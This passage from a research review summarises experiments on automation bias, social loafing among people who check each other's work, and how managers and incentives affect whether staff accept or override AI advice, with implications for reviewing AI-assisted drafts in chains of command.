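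Suppose a check takes effort equal to a tenth of the value of a right decision. With a = 2, the AI alone would be right 75 per cent of the time, and the recruiter checks 80 per cent of candidates and gets 1 per cent of decisions wrong. With a = 3, the AI alone would be right 87.5 per cent of the time, but the recruiter checks only 41 per cent of candidates and gets 1.6 per cent of decisions wrong. The recruiter is better off with the more accurate AI because the effort saved outweighs the extra errors, but the employer gets worse decisions.

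This result assumes that checking always works. In the example, a useless AI leads to perfect decisions because the recruiter checks everyone. Real recruiters are less reliable. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, those without AI were right 72 per cent of the time.

Dell’Acqua hired 181 recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick out candidates with strong enough maths skills. The applications came from a survey that had tested people's maths, so the right answers were known. Recruiters worked with a perfect AI, one that was right about 85 per cent of the time, one that was right about 75 per cent, or no AI. The instructions stated how accurate their AI was. The results below cover the last 32 applications. The figure for each AI is the average for recruiters without AI plus that AI's estimated effect.

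| AI's accuracy on its own | How often recruiters followed it | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72% | 20 seconds |
| About 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| About 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Perfect | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the 75 per cent AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85 per cent AI, who spent about as long as recruiters with no AI. The difference seems to come more from the weaker AI making people work harder than from the stronger one making them slack off.

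The evidence that the stronger AI led to worse decisions is thin. The two groups' accuracy differed by about one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). Recruiters with the weaker AI had a larger lead on a ten-point measure that also took account of their confidence, but that difference was borderline (p-values of 0.05 and 0.06).

The recruiters also trusted good advice too little. Those with the 85 per cent AI could have matched its accuracy by following it every time, but they overrode it in about a quarter of cases and were about ten points less accurate. Recruiters with the perfect AI knew that it was right in more than 99 per cent of cases, and still overrode it 15 per cent of the time.

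### When people use machine advice too little

Professional radiologists make a similar mistake. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. If a radiologist and the AI reached the same view from the same features of a scan, the radiologist would have counted some of the evidence twice.

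Confidence in their own ability makes people less likely to take advice. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people who had identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answer after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who had got every one wrong. Some of this reluctance is sensible, since skilled people need less help.

In a 2015 study, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperforms humans overall. In 2018 they reported that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output, even slightly. An officer who edits an AI's draft has that kind of control, so he or she may be less averse to using the AI than someone who can only accept or reject its advice.

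Beck and colleagues found no such reaction to early mistakes. Workers whose first three AI figures were all wrong later performed about as well as workers whose first three were all right, and missed errors about as often. One possible reason is that some workers never noticed the early errors.

In a review chain, aversion to machine advice creates work for later reviewers. A supervisor who changes a correct draft adds an error, and the next reader may trust the change because a person made it.

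### Who defers

Attitudes to AI were the strongest predictor of performance in the emissions experiment, ahead of age, sex and ethnicity. Sceptics caught more errors than workers who liked AI, but they also rejected more correct figures. Fewer than half of the workers had taken the survey that measured these attitudes.

Distrust did not protect the Greek teachers in the same way. Dolan (2026) reported in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* that they rated the AI as less fair and less competent than a colleague, and that most did not want to use it. Yet they deferred more to its harsh scores than to a colleague's. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, younger teachers, those with postgraduate qualifications and those confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI score. Beck and colleagues similarly found that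 workers under 35 missed more errors than older ones.

Knowing more about AI may help, but only past a certain point. Horowitz and Kahn scored people on their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. People with the lowest scores had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. This rose to 25 per cent in the middle of the range and fell to 16 per cent at the top. The researchers compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. These figures cover both right and wrong advice, so a lower chance of changing an answer does not necessarily mean better judgement.

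In the hiring experiment, Wilson and colleagues found that earlier experience of hiring or of AI did not change how far people followed the biased recommendations. Their opinion of the advice did affect this, but even those who thought it poor or unimportant sometimes followed it. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made participants up to 13 per cent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about the job.

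In Dell'Acqua's experiment, more experienced recruiters did better than less experienced ones when given the weakest AI, and worse when given the perfect one. They were more inclined to follow their own judgment over the AI's, which helps only when the AI is often wrong.

### Trained staff and newer systems

Much of this evidence comes from online volunteers. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report the closest test of whether it applies to the military. In May 2025 they gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier nine-country survey who were 25 or under and had some university education.

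In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture would reveal the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of rounds, and members of the public did so in 9.0 per cent. Both percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the adjusted estimates are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

The machine label made almost no difference to the cadets. Across all types of advice, their switching rate was 6.5 per cent for an AI and 6.1 per cent for a human analyst. They paid more attention to the adviser's record, and their switching rate was 8.5 per cent if it had supposedly been extensively tested and 4.6 per cent if it had not.

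Something other than military training may explain the cadets' better results. They knew more about AI than the comparison group and did better in the practice rounds, with 77 per cent right against 52 per cent. The difference in results remained after the researchers adjusted for both. But the cadets also took the test three years after the comparison group, when AI was more familiar, and the comparison group came from nine countries.

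Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds, almost the same as the public's 45.1 per cent. They conclude that whatever protected cadets from bad advice did not make them more open to good advice. The 44.4 per cent probably overstates aversion to AI advice, because it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right and had nothing to change. It is a share of 516 rounds, close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, which would be about 524 for 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, four-ninths of them with AI advice.

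DHInsights, a health news site, reported on experiments at the University of the Basque Country in which doctors judged how well a treatment worked for patients whom an AI had classified by their sensitivity to it. In one experiment, patients recovered just as often without the treatment, but the doctors failed to notice that it did nothing, even though they had the evidence. Their results closely matched those of lay people in an earlier study by the same team.

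It is harder to say how far the findings apply to current AI. The recruiters' AI came from algorithms that software engineers had written for an experiment published in 2020. In the hiring, emissions, grading and aircraft experiments, the researchers chose what the supposed AI recommended. Participants saw a name, a number or a one-line verdict. They did not have to judge several pages of fluent argument, and they could not ask the AI to explain itself.

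More accurate systems may well lead to more deference. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. If newer models make fewer simple slips, a larger share of their mistakes will be the kind that the emissions workers caught only 31 per cent of the time.

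The results could shift in either direction under the conditions of staff work. An analyst may have hours to consult the original source, while the cadets had only a picture and a few seconds to judge it. The participants in these experiments also made their decisions alone, with no subordinate's work to check and no colleague further up the chain to catch what they missed.

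## Experiments on a second person who checks after the first

A second person may catch a machine's mistake after the first person misses it. Aviation researchers had good reason to test this, since airliners typically carry two pilots as well as an autopilot.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, described an experiment with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. They flew four simulated flights on a computer. The pilot used a joystick to keep a moving circle on target, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. An automated aid announced most of these events and told the pilot what to do. The students knew that the aid was sometimes wrong and that the map and gauges were always accurate.

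In a pair, the second student acted as co-pilot. Both students had to watch the display, but only the pilot pressed the buttons. The co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

The aid failed to announce six events and gave six false instructions. On average, the crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31 per cent) and obeyed 3.25 of the six false instructions. A second crew member made no significant difference to either number. If two crew members had each missed 31 per cent of the events independently, both would have missed the same event only about 10 per cent of the time, or 0.6 of the six.

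The aid itself seems to have caused most of these misses. In another experiment in the same report, students who worked alone with the aid missed 2.44 of six unannounced events, while students with no aid missed 0.18 of them. Students with the aid still did better overall, with 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84 for those without it.

Skitka also tried some simple remedies. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction had no effect, and neither did telling students that they must check each one. Teaching them about the two kinds of error reduced the number of false instructions they obeyed to 2.59, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

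The journal article *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt, 2000) compares crews with individuals. A parallel experiment at NASA's Ames centre found the same errors among professional pilots flying in pairs, but it had no pilots working alone for comparison.

### Sharing the job of watching a machine

These experiments measured errors but not how closely each person watched the display. The two crew members might have made less effort, or they might have tried hard and overlooked the same events. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) raised this problem in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* and ran an experiment that recorded every check.

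The 36 participants, nearly all students, acted as control-room operators in a simulated chemical plant. Each had to order chemicals, change the coolant in two vessels and monitor an automated system, all at the same time. The system reported the state of a reaction chamber, such as "temperature high", and the action it would take. To check a report fully, an operator had to click on two readings. Operators who did not start checking within five seconds lost the chance.

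Some operators believed they alone were monitoring the system. Others believed the person at the next workstation was monitoring it too, and that the researchers would evaluate only their joint result. Operators who worked alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 reports. Those who thought they were sharing the job checked 85, and they checked less as the session went on.

Two people working as a pair covered 125 reports in total, 13 more than one person working alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The automated system never failed during the session, so the experiment measured effort but not whether people detected failures.

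Cymek added failures to a similar task in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), which reports two experiments. People who shared the monitoring and expected to be evaluated only as a team made fewer checks than people working alone and found 25 per cent fewer failures. Even with their results combined, two partners did no better than one person alone.

Other pairs expected to receive feedback on their individual performance after the session. Each member checked about as much as a person working alone and found about as many failures, so a pair now caught more failures than one person. Because the feedback was due only after the work was over, the improvement came from expecting it rather than learning from it.

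In a related experiment, reported in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, expecting individual feedback reduced the loafing effect but may not have removed it. Such feedback would also be harder to give in an office, because a supervisor's manager rarely learns which errors the supervisor missed, while the researchers knew where every failure was.

Group size may matter as well. Cymek and colleagues cite a 2004 calculation by Sagan in which each added person makes everyone about 15 per cent less reliable. Two or three people then do better than one, but a larger group eventually does worse. Suppose, for example, that one person alone catches 90 per cent of errors and each extra person lowers everyone's rate by 15 percentage points. Two people working independently would catch 94 per cent between them, as would three, but four would catch 91 per cent and five only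 83.

### Checking after a colleague

The operators in these studies worked side by side, much as several staff sections might comment on the same paper at once. In a chain of command, the second person usually starts after the first has finished, and can see what the first decided.

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews several conditions that psychologists have identified as making social loafing more likely. People loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, when their partner performs well, and when their work only duplicates someone else's. With a weak partner, they sometimes work harder to make up for it, which psychologists call social compensation.

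Conte and Jacobs found signs of this pattern in a 1997 study of people checking a document for errors. According to Cymek, second readers spent less time and missed more errors when a highly reliable person had already reviewed the document, but not when the first reader was less reliable. Of the tasks in these experiments, this one is the closest to reviewing a staff paper.

Cymek and Manzey (2022) tested whether hiding the first person's conclusions would help. Their participants checked the quality of chemical products while doing two other tasks. Some checked alone, and others checked first or second in a pair. In one experiment, the second checkers saw ratings from a partner who was almost never wrong. In the other, they saw no ratings.

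Second checkers who saw the ratings cut their checking substantially. They checked less and less as the session went on, and they missed more defects than people working alone. They did not put the effort they saved into the task that only they were responsible for. The ratings also did little to speed up checking, because a rating could show that a product was faulty but not which measurement was wrong.

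Blinded second checkers showed no such decline. The first checkers did not slack off in either experiment, although they knew someone would check after them. In both experiments, pairs still caught more defects than individuals did.

By contrast, there was no sign of loafing in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)* (Bertović, 2016). Participants looked for cracks and other flaws in ultrasound images of a copper component. Some of the second inspectors had been told that the first inspector was highly experienced, which should have encouraged loafing. Bertović reports that they performed better, while Cymek's summary of the study describes no difference in how many flaws they found.

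The supposed expert had found only 66 per cent of the flaws, which may explain this. Second inspectors could see that there were plenty left to find, and they seem to have given that more weight than what they had heard about the first inspector's experience.

If reviewers of AI-assisted drafts behave the same way, their effort will depend on the mistakes they notice. A draft with clean prose and correct figures might make its author look like the reliable partner in Cymek and Manzey's experiment, even if its main judgement is wrong. A few obvious slips could make the next reader more careful. Neither study tested this with written arguments.

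### Blinded and non-blinded checks of the same images

In 2024 Cymek tested both arrangements again, this time without any competing tasks. Participants searched for the letter E in grainy images that imitated mammograms. Some images also contained an F, a harmless lookalike. The images appeared four at a time and slightly blurred. Participants moved a small window over them with the mouse to sharpen one area at a time, so the computer could record how much of each image they examined and for how long.

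A coloured frame encouraged them to finish each set of four within 36 seconds, but they could take longer. Only 32 of the 320 images contained an E. There were 36 Es in total, nine in each block of 80 images.

In the blinded experiment, 60 people worked alone, as first inspectors, or as second inspectors. The members of a pair logged in together, and the second inspector waited about eight minutes for the first batch of images, which supposedly came from the partner, although their computers were not connected. Neither partner saw the other's marks, and Cymek found no loafing in either position.

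The non-blinded experiment had 57 participants. Second inspectors now saw marks that seemed to be their partner's, but Cymek had scripted them. In the first three blocks, every E was marked and nothing else was. In the last block there were no marks, as if a reliable colleague had become tired or distracted, and the second inspector had to find all nine Es unaided.

| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair combined |
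|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded: Es found per block, out of 9 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| Non-blinded: Es found in last block, out of 9 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| Non-blinded: seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| Non-blinded: false alarms in 320 images | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 4.3 |

Second inspectors who saw the marks spent 7.0 seconds on each image, significantly less than the 8.9 seconds first inspectors spent, but not significantly different from the 7.6 seconds spent by people working alone. About two-thirds of the gap between first and second inspectors came from first inspectors taking longer than people working alone.

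Cymek suggests that first inspectors may have taken more care because a partner would see their marks, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.072). If the effect is real, a chain that starts with an AI model would lose it, because a model's accuracy does not depend on who reads its output.

The second inspectors searched for less time but found nearly as many of the nine unmarked Es as people working alone (3.1 versus 3.2). With only 19 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences, so it could have missed a moderate decline.

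Second inspectors also raised far fewer false alarms. The inspectors may have become more cautious about adding marks of their own after seeing a partner who was always right. In a review chain, a reviewer who is similarly slow to object would send back fewer correct drafts but also miss more errors.

Some of the reduced effort may have been deliberate. Second inspectors agreed less strongly than first inspectors that they had worked as hard as they would have alone, with average ratings of 5.2 and 6.1 out of 7. The difference was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.051). Cymek takes it as a sign of a conscious strategy, such as treating the second inspection as a quick check.

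Pairs found more Es than individuals in both experiments. In the last block, blinded pairs found 70 per cent and non-blinded pairs 67 per cent, a small difference between two separate experiments. The figure for non-blinded pairs is also partly artificial, because Cymek calculated it by adding up the finds of first and second inspectors who had never exchanged work. Real first inspectors found only 45 per cent of the Es, so second inspectors who saw their actual marks would have had a much less reliable partner and might have searched harder.

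Cymek cites a study of breast screening in the Netherlands that found similar results in real work. Blinded second readings detected marginally more cancers than non-blinded ones but produced slightly more false alarms.

The measured benefit of blinding was therefore substantial in the chemical-products task but very small in the image search. Cymek thinks workload may explain the difference, since people in the chemical-products task had other jobs to do at the same time. The two tasks also differed in other ways, so this is a guess. If it is right, a supervisor who reviews drafts between meetings would benefit more from a blinded check than one who only reviews.

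### Checking after a robot

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) made the first checker a machine. Their 42 student participants searched images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults, again by moving a sharpening window over each image. Before they started, they watched a robotic arm called Panda move a camera over a tray of boards.

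Some participants then worked alone on boards they believed were different from the robot's. Others believed they were double-checking boards the robot had inspected, and saw red marks around the defects it had supposedly found. They could hear it working behind a partition. The robot did not inspect anything, and the researchers had scripted its marks.

Everyone saw the same 320 images, which contained 96 defects. The marks covered every defect in the first 240 images and 19 of the 24 in the last 80. The researchers compared how many of the five unmarked defects each group found.

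People working alone found 4.2 of the five on average, while people checking after the robot found 3.3 and so missed about twice as many. Yet the two groups spent the same time searching, about 11 seconds an image by the end, and examined about the same share of each board. Both groups also said they had worked hard and felt responsible for the result.

People who checked the boards after the robot kept moving the mouse over them, but Cymek and colleagues suggest that they paid less attention to what it uncovered. An organisation that measured only how long its reviewers spent or how many documents they opened would not notice such a decline.

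The result needs repeating with more people. The published p-value of 0.029 fits a one-sided test, which checks only for a decline. A test for a difference in either direction would give about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Besides lower motivation, another possible cause is the rarity of unmarked defects. People working alone had been finding them throughout the session, while those who followed the robot had gone through 240 images that contained none. Researchers have long known that people tend to overlook things that rarely appear, which is why airport X-ray machines insert fake images of weapons to keep security staff alert. A second reviewer could therefore miss an AI's rare mistakes even while trying hard, in which case individual feedback alone might not be enough.

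The study had no group that checked after a human inspector, so it does not show that having a machine check first is worse than having a person check first. Onnasch and Panayotidis compared human and robot partners in 2020, but their task was simpler and did not involve checking anyone's work. Participants filled gift bags with cotton balls, either alone or with a human or robot partner. Their performance did not differ between these conditions, although they tended to report the least effort when working with the robot.

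### A person who used AI, then a second person

None of these experiments passed a machine's assessment to one person and then to a second. Skitka's crews and Cymek's control-room operators worked in pairs, with both people watching the machine at the same time. In the chemical-products and image-search experiments, the second person checked what seemed to be a human's work. In the robot study, no second person checked after the first.

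Lijo's experiment had no people in the chain. *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, by Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues, applies the idea of loafing to people who accept a machine's recommendations without thinking them through. Such loafing could weaken the first human check, but the concept does not cover a colleague who checks afterwards.

The missing experiment matters because the miss rates of two successive reviewers multiply. In the robot study, people working alone found 85 per cent of the five defects, and people who followed the robot found 66 per cent. If 100 errors in AI drafts passed through two independent reviewers who each caught 85 per cent, about 2 would get through both. Suppose the first reviewer catches only 66 per cent because a machine wrote the drafts, and the second catches a quarter fewer than 85 per cent because a colleague has already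 checked them. About 12 errors would then get through.

That figure combines losses from two different tasks, so it is only an illustration. The second reviewer's effort may depend on whether they know the first used AI. The damage would be greatest if the first reviewer had forwarded the AI's text without checking it, because the second would then be relying on a check that never took place.

The existing experiments also differ from staff work in ways that could change the result. Sessions lasted about 48 to 90 minutes, and most participants were students. Partners were usually strangers separated by a partition, and neither had authority over the other. They searched for letters, defects or faulty readings that anyone could recognise after brief practice. A supervisor, by contrast, may have to decide whether three ambiguous reports justify a conclusion, and more effort does not always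 settle that question.

Participants may loaf less in a laboratory because they know someone is studying them. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, Cymek called the laboratory setting the main limitation of the robot study and said the next step was to test skilled workers in their normal jobs. The researchers expect motivation to fall further in long, routine shifts with little feedback. However, an officer whose name goes on an assessment may feel more responsible for it than a student does for a set of images.

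Much of this evidence also comes from researchers at the Technical University of Berlin, including Bertović's doctoral thesis and the experiments by Cymek, Manzey and Onnasch. Several of these studies use variants of the same software. Independent teams have not yet shown that the difference between blinded and non-blinded checks holds for written assessments.

### When a weaker second check is still worth having

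A second checker can do worse than someone working alone and still improve the final result. In the robot study, for example, people working alone found about 80 per cent of the defects. The robot's scripted marks covered 91 of the 96 defects, and the people who checked after it found an average of 3.3 of the remaining five. If they left the robot's correct marks in place, robot and person together caught 98 per cent.

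If the second checker had paid full attention, that figure would have risen to about 99 per cent. The person checked less well after the robot, but the two together still did far better than a person alone because this robot was so accurate.

The same reasoning applies to two people. Suppose that sharing a job makes each person catch a quarter fewer errors, as in Cymek's 2018 experiments, and that the two tend to miss different errors. If one person working alone catches 60 per cent, each member of a pair catches 45 per cent, and together they catch about 70 per cent. The pair does better than one person if that person alone would catch less than about 89 per cent. Above that level, loafing loses more errors than the second person adds. The threshold is lower if partners tend to miss the same errors.

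Cymek recommends double checks mainly for work in which individuals perform far below the desired level. In the image search, one person found only about 40 per cent of the Es, so even a hurried second inspector had many left to find. Cymek adds that double checks suit work in which missed errors do much more harm than false alarms, since pairs find more errors but also raise more false alarms.

A second check would be much less useful if it made the first person careless, as can happen in Ye's model when analysts are rewarded only for the final result. The experiments are somewhat reassuring, because first checkers did not become less careful in Bertović's study, in Cymek and Manzey's, or in either of Cymek's image searches. But none of these people had an AI draft that they could pass on with almost no work.

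The remaining drawback of a second review is the time it takes. Suppose a first reviewer has passed 1,000 drafts, 20 of which still contain an error, and a second reviewer spends 15 minutes on each draft, or 250 hours in total. A second reviewer who catches 60 per cent of the remaining errors stops 12 of them, at about 21 hours per error. One who has relaxed and catches only 20 per cent stops 4, at more than 60 hours per error. That would be a poor use of time for small errors in a company's slides, but reasonable for target nominations, where a single error could kill people.

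## Experiments on managers and the staff below them

In a chain of command, the person who checks a draft is usually the boss of the person who submitted it, whereas neither partner had authority over the other in the experiments on pairs. Rank might weaken the check, because a manager can treat mistakes as the subordinate's responsibility. It might also discourage staff from objecting to AI advice, if they expect their managers to punish them for objecting.

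### Managers checking a draft from below

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. About a week later, 857 of them took part in an experiment, and 813 passed an attention check. Participants had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with built-in errors. Human resources managers checked job descriptions, and finance managers checked budgets.

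Only the stated author varied. Some managers read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool. Others read that the author was ALEX-3, an "AI employee" that reported to them and appeared on their department's organisational chart. The rest read that the author was Alex, a human employee in the same position.

The researchers then asked managers twice whether they wanted someone else to review the documents as well. The first time, managers could request this without losing any reward tickets. The second time, managers who requested it gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half.

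| | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All managers** | | | |
| Errors caught | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| Asked for a review when it was free | 97% | 94% | 93% |
| Asked for a review with tickets at stake | 46% | 48% | 45% |
| **Organisation has AI agents on its chart** | | | |
| Errors caught | 37% | 30% | 42% |
| Asked for a review with tickets at stake | 50% | 72% | 36% |
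| **Organisation has none** | | | |
| Errors caught | 42% | 44% | 41% |
| Asked for a review with tickets at stake | 45% | 42% | 48% |

The figures for the two employee labels are the AI-tool average plus the label's estimated effect. Across all managers, the label did not significantly affect the errors they caught or their requests with tickets at stake.

The label mattered only to managers whose own organisations already list AI agents on their charts, who made up 23 per cent of those surveyed. When the author was an AI employee, they caught 30 per cent of errors, compared with 37 per cent for the AI tool. They also held themselves less responsible for the documents. Their own share of the responsibility fell from 51 to 42 per cent, and the AI's rose from 19 to 27 per cent. One manager described colleagues asking why "Kevin", their AI agent, had made a mistake, according to Krass, in *Adding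 AI to the Org Chart?*

The paper's headline figure is a 16 per cent drop in "error catching", measured by the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision (the share of a manager's flags that pointed to real errors). The detection rate fell by about 19 per cent. Precision also fell, from about 70 to 62 per cent, although this result is less certain. Managers who only trusted the AI employee more would probably have flagged fewer things without losing precision, so the drop in both measures looks more like careless reading.

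This is weaker evidence than a difference across all managers would have been. If 23 per cent of the 813 came from such organisations, each condition had only about 60 of these managers. They also worked for larger employers on average and held less senior posts. Wiles and colleagues found no similar pattern when they divided managers by firm size, industry or daily AI use, which makes those explanations less likely. The descriptions also differed in more than the label. They said that managers had "recently started using" the AI tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months.

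BCG, the consulting firm that employs several of the researchers, summarised the research in *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026). The summary gives the drop as 18 per cent but does not mention that it applied only to a subgroup.

### Passing the check to someone else

The managers who caught fewer errors also asked for more help. Wiles called this "kicking it down the road" in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. But many were right to ask, because they had missed more than half of the errors. Under the researchers' scoring rule, managers in this subgroup made the right choice about extra review roughly 68 per cent of the time with the AI employee and 51 per cent with the AI tool.

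The extra reviews could make up for the weaker first check. With the AI tool, managers in the subgroup missed 63 per cent of errors and asked for a review half the time. With the AI employee, they missed 70 per cent and asked for a review 72 per cent of the time. If requests were unrelated to how many errors a manager had missed, the same total number of errors would be caught in both cases when the extra reviewer caught about 37 per cent of the errors they received. If the reviewer caught more than that, the AI employee's documents would end up with fewer errors than the AI tool's, but would go through more reviews.

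Nobody carried out these extra reviews, so the experiment does not show how well they would have worked. Social loafing could push the extra reviewer below 37 per cent, particularly if the manager requested the review without admitting how little checking they had done.

### Penalties for rejecting AI advice

Managers also affect the chain through what they reward. Mirko Kremer of Frankfurt School, with Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam of ESMT Berlin, studied this in a laboratory experiment reported in Workplace Journal's *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations even when correct* (January 2025). Participants acting as decision-makers received an AI recommendation and could follow it or use their own judgement. Other participants, acting as managers, then set the decision-makers' bonuses. Some managers saw all the recommendations, some saw one and some saw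 none.

ResponseSource's press release *Workers are punished for ignoring AI advice* reports that managers paid lower bonuses to people who didn't follow the AI's advice, even when this led to a better outcome. Decision-makers responded by following the AI too often, and their decisions got worse. The press release doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the penalty. Gaskell's *Managers Punish Employees For Not Using Gen AI To Make Decisions* reports that penalties were especially likely when the decision turned out badly.

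One possible reason is that managers could see that someone had rejected the advice but not what that person knew, so a careful objection would look the same as a careless one. The researchers recommend helping managers evaluate the reasons for rejecting advice, as well as the result.

Such penalties could keep staff from objecting even when they think the AI is probably wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and an analyst thinks the AI's answer is wrong with probability p. A mistake made by following the AI brings the analyst 1 unit of blame, and a mistake made by overriding it brings k units. Overriding carries less expected blame only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). If both mistakes bring equal blame, an analyst trying to minimise blame objects when more than 50 per cent sure that the AI is wrong. The threshold rises to 67 per cent if a failed override brings twice as much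 blame, and to 75 per cent if it brings three times as much.

Penalising successful overrides further raises the confidence an analyst needs before objecting. If the analyst loses 2 units for a failed override and half a unit for a successful one, they should object only when more than 80 per cent sure.

Three people in a chain might each have separate evidence and be 70 per cent sure that the AI is wrong. If each must be 75 per cent sure before objecting, none of them will object. If the AI was equally likely to be right or wrong before considering their evidence, the combined evidence would make it about 93 per cent likely to be wrong, but the commander would see three approvals and no recorded doubts. These reviewers stay silent even though they think the AI is probably wrong, whereas those in the earlier cascade example stayed silent because they thought it was probably right.

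*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) makes a similar assumption in a formal model of AI advice. In the model, an error is worse for the decision-maker if it follows a departure from the algorithm's recommendation, for instance because departures trigger audits. A doctor might order an unnecessary test because missing a disease after the algorithm recommended testing would look worse than missing it without that advice. Under certain conditions, the algorithm should make a recommendation less often if departing from it comes to have worse consequences for the decision-maker.

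Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied real bail decisions in which judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases and not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 40 per cent. Following a recommendation may give a judge some protection from blame if the defendant later commits a crime, but the increase alone does not prove that judges were seeking that protection.

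People face pressure to follow advice from humans as well as from AI. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants could spend points to punish people who had received advice from an AI or a human. They punished people who defied the advice more than those who followed it. Following a human's advice also shifted more responsibility to the adviser than following an AI's. An officer might therefore be better protected from blame by following a respected colleague than by following a model. However, the experiment concerned selfish and generous choices, and people may punish someone who ignores moral advice for different reasons than someone who rejects a forecast.

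Different incentives can reduce the pressure. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that paying people for independent judgement significantly reduced overreliance on AI in an experiment with 180 participants. An organisation that paid for independence would still need to distinguish useful objections from pointless ones.

### Penalties for relying on AI

Other evaluators penalise people for following AI. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 US freelancers to categorise images. They gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer to match it. An HR specialist's ratings would help decide which 30 per cent got a second job at double the pay.

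In the control group, the specialist would see only each worker's final accuracy. These workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5 per cent of cases, and 79.1 per cent of their final answers were right. Other workers knew that the specialist would also see how often they switched. They switched in 26.2 per cent of cases, and their accuracy was lower, at 76.4 per cent.

Being watched did not make them better at judging when to use the AI. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. For every 100 switches they avoided, they lost about 63 correct answers.

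The workers had been told that the specialist was instructed to judge them only on expected accuracy. Reassuring the specialist about the workers' track record did not change the workers' behaviour. Their fears had some basis. Almog later asked returning workers to rate one another and tied each rater's pay to the accuracy of the person they were matched with. The raters penalised three extra uses of AI advice slightly more than one wrong answer.

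Concern for their image, as well as money, affected how people used AI. In Almog's *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), 220 people did a similar task and then joined a one- or two-minute video call to learn whether they had won a bonus, which depended only on accuracy. Half of the participants knew that the caller would also compare their AI use with other people's. They used the AI's answer 4.5 percentage points less than the other half did, and their accuracy was 2.7 points lower.

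The workers seem to have worried most about looking unsure of themselves. When Almog let them choose a trait to highlight in public feedback, the share choosing confidence in their judgement more than doubled if the feedback would also show their AI use. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) gives a theoretical reason for such behaviour. In its model, less skilled workers have worse information of their own and should rely on the algorithm more. Following it can therefore reveal a lack of skill, so some workers override it to appear more capable.

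These results may conflict less with the Frankfurt and Berlin experiment than they seem to. Managers in that experiment could see advice that someone had rejected, while Almog's evaluators saw how often workers had abandoned their own first answers. An analyst could look both reckless for rejecting a visible recommendation and weak for admitting that it changed their mind. The safest course would then be to adopt the AI's answer and present it as their own. No one tested that choice in these experiments, but it would hide the analyst's original doubts and the AI's part in the draft from later reviewers.

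### Telling the reader that AI helped

Studies of disclosure suggest another reason for analysts to keep quiet about using AI. HEC Paris (2025) described research in which 130 mid-level managers at consulting firms judged work that analysts had produced with or without ChatGPT. HRreview's *Shadow adoption of AI ‘creates accountability challenges’ in consulting firms* reported that managers rated the AI-assisted content more highly but undervalued the analyst's effort when the analyst disclosed the AI's help. Analysts who concealed that help tended to get better evaluations.

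Disclosure can also lower workers' pay. *The AI Penalty* found that people reduced pay for workers who used AI, both in hypothetical cases and with real payments to gig workers. Workers who kept control of the main creative tasks recovered most of the loss. Almog also cites a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues in which physicians thought peers who relied on generative AI had weaker clinical skills.

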